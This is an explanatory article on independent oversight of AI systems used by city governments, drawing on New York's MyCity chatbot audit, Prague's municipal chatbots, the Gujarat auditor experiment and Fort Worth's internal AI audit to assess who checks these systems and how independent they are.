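# Independent Oversight of AI Systems Run by Cities

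## How cities use AI and what independent oversight means

Independent oversight of city AI means that people who neither build nor run a city's AI systems examine them. Cities use these systems to answer residents' questions, pick welfare files for investigation, read licence plates, detect gunshots and plan refuse lorry routes. AI here includes language models that generate text, statistical models trained on past cases, and software that recognises objects or sounds. Residents who distrust one of these systems cannot switch to a competing city hall, so cities do not face the usual pressure of losing customers over a bad product. Overseers supply part of that pressure by finding out how a system behaves and telling the public.

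Figures on how widely governments use AI are rough. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2026) cites an OECD finding that 67 per cent of member countries use AI to improve public services, mostly through chatbots, document processing and forecasts for allocating resources. Only 30 per cent use it in making policy. These figures count countries equally, regardless of how much AI each one uses. Many city projects are still trials. Silicon Highway, a company that helps cities move AI projects into full use, says 7 per cent of pilots reach full scale, according to *How cities are scaling AI into operations* (Andrews, 2026). That figure deserves some caution because the company sells help with scaling pilots.

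### Four kinds of system

Prague 10, a district of the Czech capital, put a chatbot on its website in 2026 to answer residents' questions, such as where to pay the fee for a dog. The company Nanotrix supplied it. Metro's *Nová posila radnice Prahy 10 je k dispozici ve dne v noci* describes the system as combining a language model with a search of the office's own documents. In such systems, the search first fetches passages that seem relevant to the question, and the model then writes an answer from them. The search may fetch an outdated form, or the model may write something the passages do not support. A resident who relies on the error may waste a trip or, as with some of the advice New York's chatbot gave to business owners, risk breaking the law.

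A risk-scoring system takes the data a city holds on a person or firm, such as household size, past payments and missed appointments, and returns a number meant to express how likely it is that something is wrong. Staff then investigate the files with the highest scores, as Rotterdam did with its welfare recipients. The cut-off often depends more on staffing than on suspicion. If a department has enough staff for 500 investigations a year, it investigates the 500 highest-scoring files, whatever the 500th score is. The people investigated usually get a letter or a visit from an inspector without ever seeing their score.

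Camera and sensor recognition identifies things such as a plate number or a gunshot and records the place and time. A police officer may then drive to the spot, or another program may issue a fine. iDNES.cz's *Virtuální úředník. Roboti na radnicích poradí s řidičákem i hlučnými sousedy* describes Emil, a software robot that automates the later steps of such a process in Prague 8. Emil starts from police photos and videos of illegal parking, speeding and red-light running, finds the car's owner in a register and sends the owner a demand for payment, usually to an official electronic mailbox. Emil is not a recognition model, but it shows how few steps there can be between a picture and a penalty. In 2025 its register searches succeeded 81 per cent of the time, and it sent the demands without error. An overseer would want to know how many of the remaining 19 per cent found nobody, which loses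 the city a fine, and how many found the wrong person, which would send a bill to a stranger.

Systems that control traffic or utilities take in measurements and return a setting, a schedule or a route. Andrews reports that Prague uses AI to adjust its waste-collection routes to demand, where crews once followed fixed routes. A driver carries out those instructions, but the output for a traffic signal or a water pump can go directly to the equipment. Goldsmith and Yang mention related uses in Barcelona, which has sensors for air quality and traffic flow, and Amsterdam, which uses AI analytics for its energy grid. The harm from a mistake in these systems is spread across many people. If one neighbourhood's bins overflow more often than another's, no resident has received a decision to appeal against, and the problem may show only in data for the whole city.

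### Vendor, operator, technology office, overseer

A city's AI system involves several organisations. The vendor supplies the system or the model inside it. The operator, which may be a city department, a municipal company or a contractor, runs the system from day to day. Many cities also have a central technology office that connects and secures software for the departments. The overseer checks the system and answers to neither the operator nor the vendor.

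Prague's Operátor ICT is a municipal company of this sort. The city's catalogue of innovation services, Magistrát hlavního města Prahy's *Katalog inovačních služeb HMP*, describes it as a joint-stock company that provides information technology to the city, its districts and other city companies. It runs a data platform, the app for public-transport tickets and the portal residents use to deal with the authorities. It also builds and runs the tool that measures how full the waste containers are, and arranges remote readings of energy and water meters. A mandate that covers only "city departments" could exclude such a company because it is a separate legal body. Some cities have broader rules. Seattle's AI policy, one of 24 local documents reviewed in Liu's *How U.S. Cities Are Governing AI* (2026), binds vendors, contractors and volunteers who act for the city.

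The same company can play different roles in different chains. When the district of Prague 6 introduced its chatbot, the start-up Citymind was the vendor, the district's organisation KITT 6 took part on the district's side, and Operátor ICT coordinated the project. An overseer who wanted to know why the chatbot gave a wrong answer might have to ask all three.

Prague City Hall's IT department acts as the central technology office. A freedom-of-information reply from December 2025, Magistrát hlavního města Prahy's *Poskytnutí informace podle zákona č. 106/1999 Sb., o svobodném přístupu k informacím* (2025), describes some of its powers. The department assigns access rights to the municipal camera system and, together with the security department, approves the technical parameters and funding when the police get remote access to the cameras. City Hall relies on outside suppliers for its crisis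 management information system, under service and development contracts.

Goldsmith and Yang name "fragmented responsibility across actors" as one of the risks that AI brings to city government. They use the traditional definition of accountability, a duty to explain and justify one's actions to somebody with the power to question and evaluate them. Under that definition, a long chain of actors creates a practical difficulty, because each can explain its own part without anyone having to explain the result. They also argue that AI redistributes discretion, which is officials' freedom to choose between courses of action. A risk score, for example, moves part of the choice about whom to investigate from the caseworker to whoever selected the data and set the cut-off, so an overseer who interviews only caseworkers will miss that part.

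Prague also has a possible overseer outside the city administration. In May 2025 the Czech government chose the Czech Telecommunication Office, an independent regulator, as one of the market surveillance authorities under the European Union's AI Act. The office's annual report, *Výroční zpráva Českého telekomunikačního úřadu za rok 2025* (2026), lists it among the bodies still preparing for that work.

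### Five questions about independence

Research described as "independent" may come from people who helped implement the system being evaluated. *Žilina*, an account by the vendor Citymind of a chatbot pilot in that Slovak city, cites "independent expert research" on the results. It also reports that Citymind and a university's faculty of public administration took part in the technical implementation. If members of that faculty also did the research, they were partly evaluating their own work. They may have done it well, but readers can't tell from the label alone.

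Public auditors have had to define independence for their own profession, and their definition transfers fairly well. INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, laid down its principles in a document known as the Mexico Declaration. PASAI's *8 Pillars of Independence*, from the association of audit offices in the Pacific, gives the full list of eight. Six of them reduce to five questions that one can put to any overseer of city AI:

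1. Who appoints the overseer, and who can remove them?
2. Who pays?
3. Who chooses what the overseer examines?
4. Who grants access to the system and its records?
5. Who may publish the findings, and when?

The other two principles, a legal framework that works in practice and effective follow-up on recommendations, concern whether the freedoms hold and whether anybody acts on a report. The last three questions on the list correspond to independence in the strict sense, which is the freedom to choose what to examine, obtain the evidence and publish the result without the operator's consent. Appointment and money matter because they give other people leverage over that freedom. A commissioner whom the mayor can dismiss may hesitate to publish, even with every right to do so.

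A hypothetical city has an Algorithm Commissioner. The mayor nominates her for a single six-year term, and only two thirds of the council can remove her. The central technology office pays for her staff and office from its budget. She chooses her own subjects. City departments must give her any document she asks for, but she may test a vendor's system only if the vendor agrees. She decides when to publish, but the operator first gets two weeks to point out factual errors.

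She is well protected on appointment and removal. The two weeks for corrections do no harm, because the operator may comment on the report but cannot hold it back. Her budget is a weakness because the technology office, which runs some of the systems she examines, can cut her staff after an unwelcome report while leaving her right to publish intact. The worst gap is access. If a vendor refuses to let her test a risk score it supplies, she may have to rely on the manual and the contract. She can find the paperwork in order and publish that finding freely, but residents still will not know whether the score identifies the right people.

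Both faults can be fixed. The council could set the overseer's budget directly, for several years at a time, and the city could write a right to test systems into its contracts with vendors. The overseer would still not be fully independent, because someone has to appoint and pay her. In a democracy, elected politicians should probably do both, but whoever appoints and pays an overseer should not also run the system or be the one blamed if it fails.

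Outsiders with no right of access can learn little. The person who sent the request to Prague's City Hall (Magistrát hlavního města Prahy) also asked how it secures access rights, audit and encryption on its data networks. City Hall answered that this information was non-public and strategic. It may have good security reasons for withholding it, but an overseer with a legal right of access could read the material in confidence and report whether the controls work.

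### Three layers of checking

The team that builds or runs a city's AI system tests it, usually before any independent overseer does. Another office in the administration may also review it against the city's rules. An auditor from outside the administration may then examine the system against stated criteria, using evidence the auditor has gathered or verified, and report the findings.

Citymind's *Prague 6* is a typical example of a vendor testing its own product. It reports that questions about identity cards made up 16.1 per cent of all queries to the district's chatbot, and that the chatbot answered 75.6 per cent of them correctly. The result is useful, and not flattering, since about one question in four did not get a correct answer. But before relying on it, an auditor would take a sample of the questions and have someone other than the vendor mark the answers.

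A control office is further removed from the system than its operator, but often examines fewer aspects of it. Prague's IT department checks whether new systems fit the existing network and comply with cybersecurity law, according to Magistrát hlavního města Prahy. A chatbot could pass both checks and still give residents wrong answers. Other control offices look at the effects on people. *Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities*, from the United Nations-backed initiative U4SSC, recommends impact assessments but allows cities to limit them to systems with potentially high impact, because each assessment takes money and effort. Whatever its remit, a control office belongs to the same administration as the operator and usually reports its findings to the same leadership.

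Corporate auditors divide these roles differently. In the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, IIA (2020), management fills both the first line and the second, which covers risk and compliance. Internal audit is the third line, and external assurance providers stand outside all three. Protecht, a risk-management firm, notes that a newer edition keeps this structure. Internal audit has its own line because, as Chartered IIA's *Explained* sets out, internal auditors report directly to the governing body and not to the managers whose work they examine. In a city, the five questions are a better guide than the job title to how an internal auditor should be classified. An internal auditor who reports to the head of the administration is effectively a control office, while one who reports to the elected council, with a protected post and budget, comes close to an outside auditor.

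An employee who approves each output is part of the team's own checks, not independent oversight. Many cities have a person confirm what the system proposes before it affects a resident, an arrangement known as a "human in the loop". Some rules depend on this. Liu reports that Nashville prohibits fully automated decisions that may substantially affect residents and lack meaningful human oversight. A careful employee will catch individual mistakes, which makes the city better off. But the operator hires and pays the employee and decides which cases they review and how long they have for each, and the employee has no right to publish anything.

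The employee also sees too little of the system to judge it. Suppose a risk score wrongly flags 50 out of 1,000 honest people in one district and 100 out of 1,000 in another. The employee receives these 150 files over several months, mixed in with correctly flagged ones. No single file shows that honest people in the second district are twice as likely to be flagged, and the employee never sees the files that the system didn't flag. Somebody has to count everyone the system scored, including the people it didn't flag, to find the difference.

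U4SSC lists "human in the loop" provisions among the design guidelines and specifications of an AI system, alongside the decision about how much autonomy the system should have. The employee who approves the system's proposals is therefore part of the system, and an auditor has to test the employee's decisions along with the software. The auditor does this by checking how often the employee overrules a proposal and whether the overruled proposals were the wrong ones.

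## Why an operator's own checks are not enough

An operator usually knows its system better than outsiders do and can test it whenever it likes. New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) had both advantages with the MyCity chatbot, which answered questions about running a business and, later, about city services in general. OTI's staff reviewed the chatbot's answers every week and reported that more than 95 per cent were accurate. But auditors for the city's comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, checked the August 2025 figures and calculated accuracy rates as low as 84.8 per cent.

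### The MyCity audit

OTI launched the chatbot in September 2023 as part of MyCity, a portal that Mayor Eric Adams had promised as a single place to apply for city services. In early 2024, two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested the chatbot, which told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), Adams acknowledged the problems but kept the chatbot running. The city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal advice. In March 2025, OTI extended the chatbot to content from 311, the city's general information service.

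The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, published on 30 December 2025, covers the whole portal, on which the office had spent more than $100 million. Only a few pages are about the chatbot. The auditors asked it ordinary questions about city procedures and questions that journalists had already found it answered wrongly, and they made inappropriate requests. They also tested it in languages other than English.

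The auditors asked the chatbot some questions more than once. When they asked whether a restaurant could dispose of its trash five feet from its property line, the chatbot first replied that it had no information because it only covered New York City government topics. Asked again in the same words, it gave a detailed answer. Small changes in wording could also change the response. The chatbot gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when the auditors moved "kid" to the end. Even typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could make a difference. The auditors warned that people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language might suffer most from this.

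OTI officials acknowledged the inconsistencies and explained that generative AI may not give the same answer every time. Differences in phrasing alone do no harm, but a restaurant owner who gets a refusal gets worse service than one who is told the rule. The auditors pointed to federal guidance that AI systems should behave reliably across circumstances.

According to the auditors, OTI's weekly report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent responses. Their account is a little unclear, because elsewhere they write that OTI's July and August reports listed "inconsistent or inaccurate responses" among the problems to fix. OTI did catch some failures. Its staff analysed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found 23 about government services that it had not, including one about who the mayor was. But a reviewer reading a log sees most questions only once, so somebody has to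 repeat questions deliberately to find out whether one that got a good answer would fail a minute later.

OTI and the auditors disagreed about accuracy because they used different denominators. OTI divided accurate answers by the number of "user prompts recorded". The auditors divided by the number of questions people had asked, which gave between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent for August. For example, if users ask 1,000 questions, the operator records 890 of them and staff mark 848 answers as accurate, the operator can report 848/890, or 95.3 per cent. An auditor who counts every question gets 848/1,000, or 84.8 per cent. Both use the same 848 accurate answers, but the share without an accurate answer rises from about 5 in 100 to about 15 in 100.

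The auditors showed that OTI's figure was unreliable, but their own range isn't the true accuracy rate either. They divided by every question, which in effect counted each unrecorded one as a failure, though some of those may have been spam or received a good answer. They also relied on OTI's judgement of which answers were accurate. OTI had left answers with "room for improvement" out of its rate, so a stricter marker might have reached a lower figure. The auditors did not mark a random sample themselves, and they state that their test results cannot be projected to all the chatbot's answers.

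### What the users' ratings can show

Users could also rate an answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In July and August 2025 they asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, of which 50 were negative. The auditors reported that 71.4 per cent of the people who gave feedback were dissatisfied. OTI put negative feedback at around 2.25 per cent of all responses. The same 50 clicks roughly produce both figures:

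- 50 / 70 = 71.4 per cent
- 50 / 2,200 = 2.3 per cent

Neither is the share of all answers that left the user dissatisfied. To calculate that share, one also needs to know how many of the 2,130 unrated answers did so. Call that number *d*:

share dissatisfied = (50 + *d*) / 2,200, where *d* lies between 0 and 2,130

Based on the ratings alone, the share of dissatisfied users could be anywhere from 2.3 per cent, if every silent user was satisfied (*d* = 0), to 99.1 per cent (2,180/2,200), if every silent user was dissatisfied.

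OTI's figure is therefore the lowest possible one, and the auditors rightly objected that it counts silent users as satisfied. The auditors' own figure of 71.4 per cent describes all users only if the silent ones were as dissatisfied as those who clicked. That seems doubtful, since annoyed people may be quicker to click, although some will close the page instead. If one silent user in ten was dissatisfied, the share of all users who were dissatisfied would be about 12 per cent.

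Collecting more ratings in the same way would not help. With 700 ratings from 22,000 questions, 500 of them negative, the share of negative opinions could still be anywhere from 2.3 to 99.1 per cent. A random sample would narrow that range, because the overseer would choose whom to ask and could follow up with people who did not reply. A few hundred cases are often enough for a rough estimate.

Users can also be satisfied with wrong answers. An employer who is wrongly told that he may keep part of his workers' tips might be pleased and give the answer a thumbs up. To measure accuracy, someone who knows the city's rules has to check a random sample of answers, including those nobody complained about.

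### OTI's reply and the end of the chatbot

OTI disagreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations.

| The auditors recommended that OTI should | OTI's reason for disagreeing |
|---|---|
| Review whether to continue, change or end MyCity | The auditors misread a long-term project, though a review with the new administration would be welcome |
| Write a detailed plan with requirements, deadlines and costs | The auditors favoured a rigid planning model; OTI plans in short cycles and has other controls |
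| Set up a dedicated project management team | MyCity already has at least 15 project management roles |
| Hold vendors to their deliverables, deadlines and budgets | OTI already does so, and its contracts allow deliverables to change |
| Alert or stop childcare applicants who are ineligible | State rules leave eligibility to social services agencies, with exceptions that software cannot yet handle |
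| Meet the city's standards for response times | MyCity already meets them; the auditors used the wrong standard and a poor tool |
| Test the chatbot with questions designed to expose its flaws | OTI already does so, and the chatbot is 95 to 99 per cent accurate |

To support its last answer, OTI gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary had too little detail for them to tell whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. The test also could not have covered the 311 material, which OTI added in 2025.

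The city shut down the chatbot soon after the audit, but may not have done so because of it. Zohran Mamdani succeeded Adams as mayor on 1 January 2026. At a press conference on 28 January (VICE, *NYC’s New Mayor Is Killing the City’s Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot*), he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. He was looking for savings to close a $12 billion budget gap. His spokesperson said a member of his transition team had seen the reporting by The Markup and THE CITY and suggested the chatbot as a possible cut. By 4 February the city had taken it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), and a notice on its page said the "beta test has ended".

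In the about 22 months after The Markup reported in April 2024 that the chatbot was still active, OTI put up warnings, improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take, but had no plans to move it out of testing. Outsiders had found the faults early, but the service continued until a new mayor with a budget problem ended it. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported in July that the city was also overdue in creating an office to evaluate its algorithmic tools.

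### Auditors whom the audited party pays

Having an operator hire an auditing firm to check figures the city distrusts can fail badly, and there is good evidence of this from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The state's pollution regulator had recognised the problem and approached researchers in 2009 about reforming the system.

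*Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 plants. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system, in which auditors were assigned to plants at random and paid from a common pool. Other people checked the auditors' readings, and auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports. The remaining plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Because the plants were picked at random, a large difference between the groups is good evidence of the new system's effect.

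Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of audit reports falsely put a plant's pollution below the legal standard. For particulates, the fine matter in smoke, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that auditors placed nearly three quarters of plants just below the standard, although only 19 per cent belonged there. Accidental measurement errors would fall on both sides of the limit, so this cluster just below it suggests that auditors were choosing the results.

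Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to submit a false reading, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. That reduction would bring the 29 per cent above down to about 6 per cent. The plants also cut their emissions by 28 per cent. But the researchers tested the changes as a package, so a city cannot tell from the result how much it would gain from random assignment alone, or from a central pool without the re-checks.

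A consultancy that hopes for another contract from a welfare department has much the same reason to approve the department's risk score as a Gujarat auditor had to approve a plant's chimney emissions. The Gujarat plants also paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to carry out in full, so many auditors probably skipped some of the tests. A city that pays a firm for two days' work cannot expect it to mark several hundred chatbot answers, and will probably get only a review of the paperwork.

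Re-checking an audit is less straightforward for a chatbot than it was in Gujarat, where a second team could measure a physical quantity against a legal limit. Two competent people may disagree about whether a vague chatbot answer is accurate, and once the vendor updates the model, a second tester is examining a different system. But asking a chatbot the same 500 questions again costs far less than sending people to 500 factories, provided the city has kept the version the first auditor tested.

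The fall in pollution is the hardest result to apply to OTI. Plants presumably polluted less because accurate readings went to a regulator with power over them, whereas OTI could reject every recommendation it received. The experiment also compared two ways of hiring outside auditors, so it did not measure in-house checks like OTI's. Still, if auditors skew their results to keep a customer, staff who assess their own system probably face a similar temptation.

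### Employees who approve each output

In some systems, unlike the MyCity chatbot, an employee approves each output before it affects a resident. That employee cannot see patterns across thousands of cases, and Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that they will catch even individual mistakes. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts that call for human oversight, by which he means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a prediction. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

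Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to get around, since an agency can have somebody click "approve". Giving people discretion to override the system is a more serious safeguard, but Green cites many studies in which they used it badly. People tend to defer to an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. Judges in the United States, by contrast, often depart from risk scores. In several jurisdictions they frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

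Policies that demand "meaningful" oversight usually call for an employee who understands the system. Green found little evidence that explanations help, and in some experiments they made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. A deeper problem, according to Green, is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which can be harder than deciding without it.

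The evidence is mixed. Green mentions an evaluation which found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors by an algorithm that helps them decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. He contrasts this with a study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. For a city, a result from a working welfare office should arguably count for more than experiments with simulated decisions. Some of the overrides that Green calls detrimental may also not have been mistakes, because a judge may consider something that the score leaves out. That defence is much weaker where judges treated defendants with the same score differently by race.

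Green's evidence better supports the claim that human approval is unreliable than the stronger claim that people cannot do the job. Asking employees to write down a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can help, and Green wants researchers to evaluate rules that require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override. An overseer can test whether such measures work in a particular department, for instance by slipping files with known errors into the normal workload and counting how many the employees catch.

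Green also argues that if a policy makes an employee the safeguard, managers and vendors can blame the employee when the system fails. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers had done poor work, but they had not chosen to buy the system. New York's chatbot had no employee checking its answers, and its warnings put part of the burden on the public. By early 2026, visitors had to accept that answers might be inaccurate before they could ask anything. A business owner who has to check each answer against the regulations gains little from the chatbot.

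Green proposes instead that an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, provide evidence that any human check works, and wait for public review and approval. The agency would still write the first document itself, so the benefit for residents depends on whether reviewers can test its evidence or have to accept figures as presented, like OTI's 95 per cent.

### Do outsiders misjudge systems they do not know?

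OTI complained that the comptroller's auditors lacked the technical expertise to assess MyCity. That worry is reasonable for any overseer, and some of OTI's points had merit.

The recommendation on childcare applications is the clearest example. About 46 per cent of the applications submitted through MyCity were ineligible, and the auditors suggested software that would "alert or prevent" such applications. OTI replied that state rules allow exceptions for children with special needs and for homeless families, among others, so an automatic refusal could turn away people who qualify. The auditors accept in the same report that MyCity may not be used to stop anyone from applying. An alert might still be useful, but the auditors should have removed the word "prevent" from the final text.

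OTI also objected to Google Lighthouse, the tool the auditors used to measure how quickly pages load. Lighthouse gave the childcare sites scores between 4 and 9 out of 100. OTI was right that a page scan cannot replace a test with many simultaneous users, and low scores do not prove that users were unhappy. However, OTI had also found slow pages in its own tests. The chat window took more than 24 seconds to open.

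Whether 24 seconds is too long depends on which part of the city's performance policy applies. Ordinary pages should respond within 3 seconds on average, and pages with forms or web services within 30. OTI placed the chat window in the slower class, but the auditors regarded a click on a button as simple. OTI's argument is stronger for the chatbot's answers to 311 questions, which take more computing than a click. However, OTI wrote the policy, ran the system and chose its class. An outsider may need the classes explained but is still better placed to judge whether the operator picked the convenient one.

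OTI accused the auditors of relying on "isolated examples" of the chatbot's failures without showing how common they were. This criticism is fair if the goal is an error rate, which a handful of chosen questions cannot supply. But the auditors also got contradictory answers when they repeated a question about trash, and a single contradiction is enough to show that the chatbot could be inconsistent. They found it by asking a question that a restaurant owner might ask and then repeating it, which did not require them to understand the software.

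The two sides also disagree about why the auditors did not know more. The auditors write that they asked repeatedly for planning documents over six months and did not receive adequate ones. OTI counters that it supplied hundreds of pages and gave several demonstrations, and that the auditors were not receptive to the more detailed documents it offered. Readers cannot tell from the published report who is right. An overseer with its own specialists and direct access to the records would depend less on what the operator chose to show it.

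Specialists make mistakes too, so the operator needs a chance to correct them. The comptroller's office discussed its findings with OTI on 1 December 2025, sent a draft a week later and received a written reply on 19 December. The office then published the reply in full, along with its own comments. Anyone who suspects the auditors misunderstood the childcare rules can read OTI's explanation in the same document.

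## Who oversees city AI and what makes them independent

New York City's comptroller is elected by voters, not appointed by the mayor, and so could publish a critical audit of MyCity while the mayor who had promised MyCity was still in office. Many cities have no elected comptroller and rely on an auditor who answers to the council, an inspector general who investigates misconduct, or a new office for AI. Dutch cities have municipal courts of audit. Regulators from outside the city may also have oversight powers.

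The table lists the usual answers to the five questions about independence for each of these bodies, though the details vary from city to city. The row on the inspector general draws on New York's Department of Investigation, and the row on the dedicated AI office draws on a bill introduced in New York's council in 2024.

| Overseer | Who appoints it? | Who pays? | Who chooses what it examines? | How does it get access? | Who publishes? |
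|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected comptroller | Voters | City budget | The comptroller | Requests to agencies, backed by audit powers | The comptroller |
| City auditor | Usually the council | City budget | The auditor, through a yearly plan | Surveys, interviews and requests to departments | The auditor |
| Inspector general | Mayor nominates, council confirms | City budget | The inspector general | Legal powers of investigation | Usually the inspector general |
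| Municipal court of audit | Municipal council | City budget | The court of audit | Legal right to the city's records | The court of audit |
| Dedicated AI office | Mayor | City budget | Mostly the law, with extra duties from the mayor | Agencies provide data and tools | The office |
| Outside regulator | State or national government | State or national budget | The regulator, within its legal remit | Powers in the law it enforces | The regulator |

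A mayor cannot dismiss an elected comptroller, but a comptroller who hopes to become mayor gains from finding fault with the current one. Printing the agency's reply next to the audit, as New York's comptroller did with MyCity, helps readers take that incentive into account. City auditors and courts of audit depend on the council, which does not run the systems. That protects them well as long as councillors want to know what the audits find, which they may not if the mayor's allies control the council.

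An outside regulator is the most distant from city politics, but it has many other things to do. The Czech Telecommunication Office was still preparing for its AI work when it last reported, and a regulator responsible for a whole country may never get round to one district's chatbot. A dedicated AI office has the opposite profile. It sits close to the departments and can examine a system before residents use it, whereas the comptroller's audit of MyCity came out 27 months after the chatbot's launch. (Some American cities also have civilian privacy commissions, which review surveillance technology in advance.)

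An overseer's independence should not be judged by appointment alone. The head of New York's Department of Investigation, the city's inspector general, owes the job to the mayor, but the department has still investigated City Hall. Jocelyn Strauber, whom Mayor Eric Adams appointed to lead it in 2022, oversaw the inquiry that led to his federal indictment in 2024. A judge later dismissed the charges after the Justice Department moved to drop them. amNewYork's *MAMDANI’S FIRST 100 DAYS* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani nominated the former federal prosecutor Nadia Shihata to lead the department in February 2026, subject to the council's approval.

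This is only one case, and a corruption inquiry can count on federal prosecutors, which a review of a welfare score cannot. Still, it suggests that legal powers and professional habits can make up for an appointment process that does little to protect independence. The department also has some involvement with AI. *Local Laws of 2025*, intro.nyc's list of city legislation, includes a law on the department's oversight of police surveillance technology.

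### Fort Worth's city auditor

Fort Worth, Texas, had its own internal auditors examine its AI. Fort Worth Department of Internal Audit's *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026), published on 27 February, credits two people, the city auditor and an IT auditor. They wanted to find out how city departments used AI and whether the city had written procedures for governing it. The audit covered October 2023 to March 2025, with some later checks.

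The auditors read the city's policies, interviewed staff and watched employees produce documents with AI. They also surveyed the city's other 27 departments. Fifteen replied at first and more replied later, but four never did. Twelve departments used AI for more than routine office work, six used it only for routine work such as drafting emails, and five reported no use. Seventeen of the 18 departments that used AI used ChatGPT.

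Some uses were trivial, such as writing the human resources department's holiday greetings to its staff. Others could affect residents a good deal. The police had a search package for their Flock Safety cameras that included "convoy analysis", which looks for vehicles travelling together. AI software transcribed and translated 911 calls, and the transport department used AI to help decide which roads and drains to repair first.

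The auditors found gaps in the rules. A sentence in the city's 2023 policy expressly covered contractors, but the December 2025 version dropped it. The IT department said the policy still applied to contractors, but those who run some of the city's systems would have grounds to dispute that. Employees could also still open the 2023 policy in February 2026, two months after the city replaced it.

The main findings were favourable. The Fort Worth Department of Internal Audit found no breaches of policy and concluded that employees check AI output for accuracy. The evidence for that conclusion was interviews, observation and demonstrations by employees who presumably knew that an auditor was watching, so it shows little about how they work when they are busy and unobserved. The auditors also found no case, in the departments they sampled, of staff using AI with confidential or personal information.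 But they add that the police and the emergency management department have to work with such information and that both use an AI platform for 911 calls. Software that transcribes emergency calls will normally process names, addresses and medical details, so the finding seems to leave out the use with the highest risk.

The auditors also didn't test how well the systems work. They didn't, for example, compare a sample of translated 911 calls with the recordings or check whether the road software had ranked the right roads first. The objectives didn't call for such tests, and two people could hardly have tested more than two dozen tools. Their audit is better seen as an inventory of where AI is in use, which a city needs before it can choose what to test.

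On the five questions, Fort Worth's auditors do fairly well. The report's cover lists the mayor and council and refers to an audit committee, which suggests the auditors report to elected politicians rather than to the managers they examine. They put AI on their own annual plan and published the result. Access was weaker, since four departments ignored the survey and the report mentions no consequences. The city's new AI Governance Board, which first met in February 2026, is less independent. Its members come from departments that use AI themselves, such as IT and the police, so the board is at best a control office.

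### New York's task force and algorithms officer

New York City has assigned oversight of its algorithms to four bodies since 2018, and the first three were part of the mayor's administration or dependent on it. The City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018) required the mayor to convene a task force and let him appoint its members and chair. The law covered only agencies whose heads the mayor appoints. The mayor or the chair could keep members out of meetings that might reveal a vendor's proprietary information.

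The task force had to recommend procedures for, among other things, how residents could get explanations of decisions, how the city could tell whether a system hurt some groups more than others, and what to do for people a system had harmed. The law did not require the task force to examine any systems and gave it no right to see them. The mayor had to publish the task force's report within ten days, but nobody had to follow the recommendations. The task force had to dissolve sixty days after reporting.

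According to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025), the task force took almost a year to hold a public meeting and 18 months to release a report. The second criticism is a little harsh, because the law allowed 18 months for the report. One of the co-chairs, Kelly Jin, was also the city's chief analytics officer and ran the mayor's data analytics office. She would have known the subject well, but she was helping to write recommendations for an administration in which she held a senior post.

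Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer at the task force's suggestion. The City of New York announced that the officer would continue the task force's work and act as a central resource for the public. Under the city's *EO 50*, the 2019 executive order that created the post, the officer was to advise agencies, keep up with research and write a report every two years. A steering committee of senior officials, including some from the first deputy mayor's office, was to meet every quarter.

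Adams could easily abolish the post in 2022 because a previous mayor had created it by executive order, which a new mayor can generally undo without a council vote. The post therefore lacked the legal framework that public auditors consider one of the conditions of independence. A new mayor could have eliminated the job even if the officer had excellent access and was free to publish.

The officer's duties went to the new OTI, which also ran MyCity. This made one office responsible for both the city's AI policy and some of the systems it covered. In 2023 OTI published an AI Action Plan with 37 goals. By November 2025 it said it had "addressed" 35 of them, but City & State could not establish how many it had finished. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the council's technology committee, dismissed the plan as "words on a page". An OTI spokesperson objected that the city had convened a panel of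 experts, issued preliminary guidance and held public listening sessions. These steps are useful, but none would have stopped an agency from using a faulty tool.

### The GUARD Act

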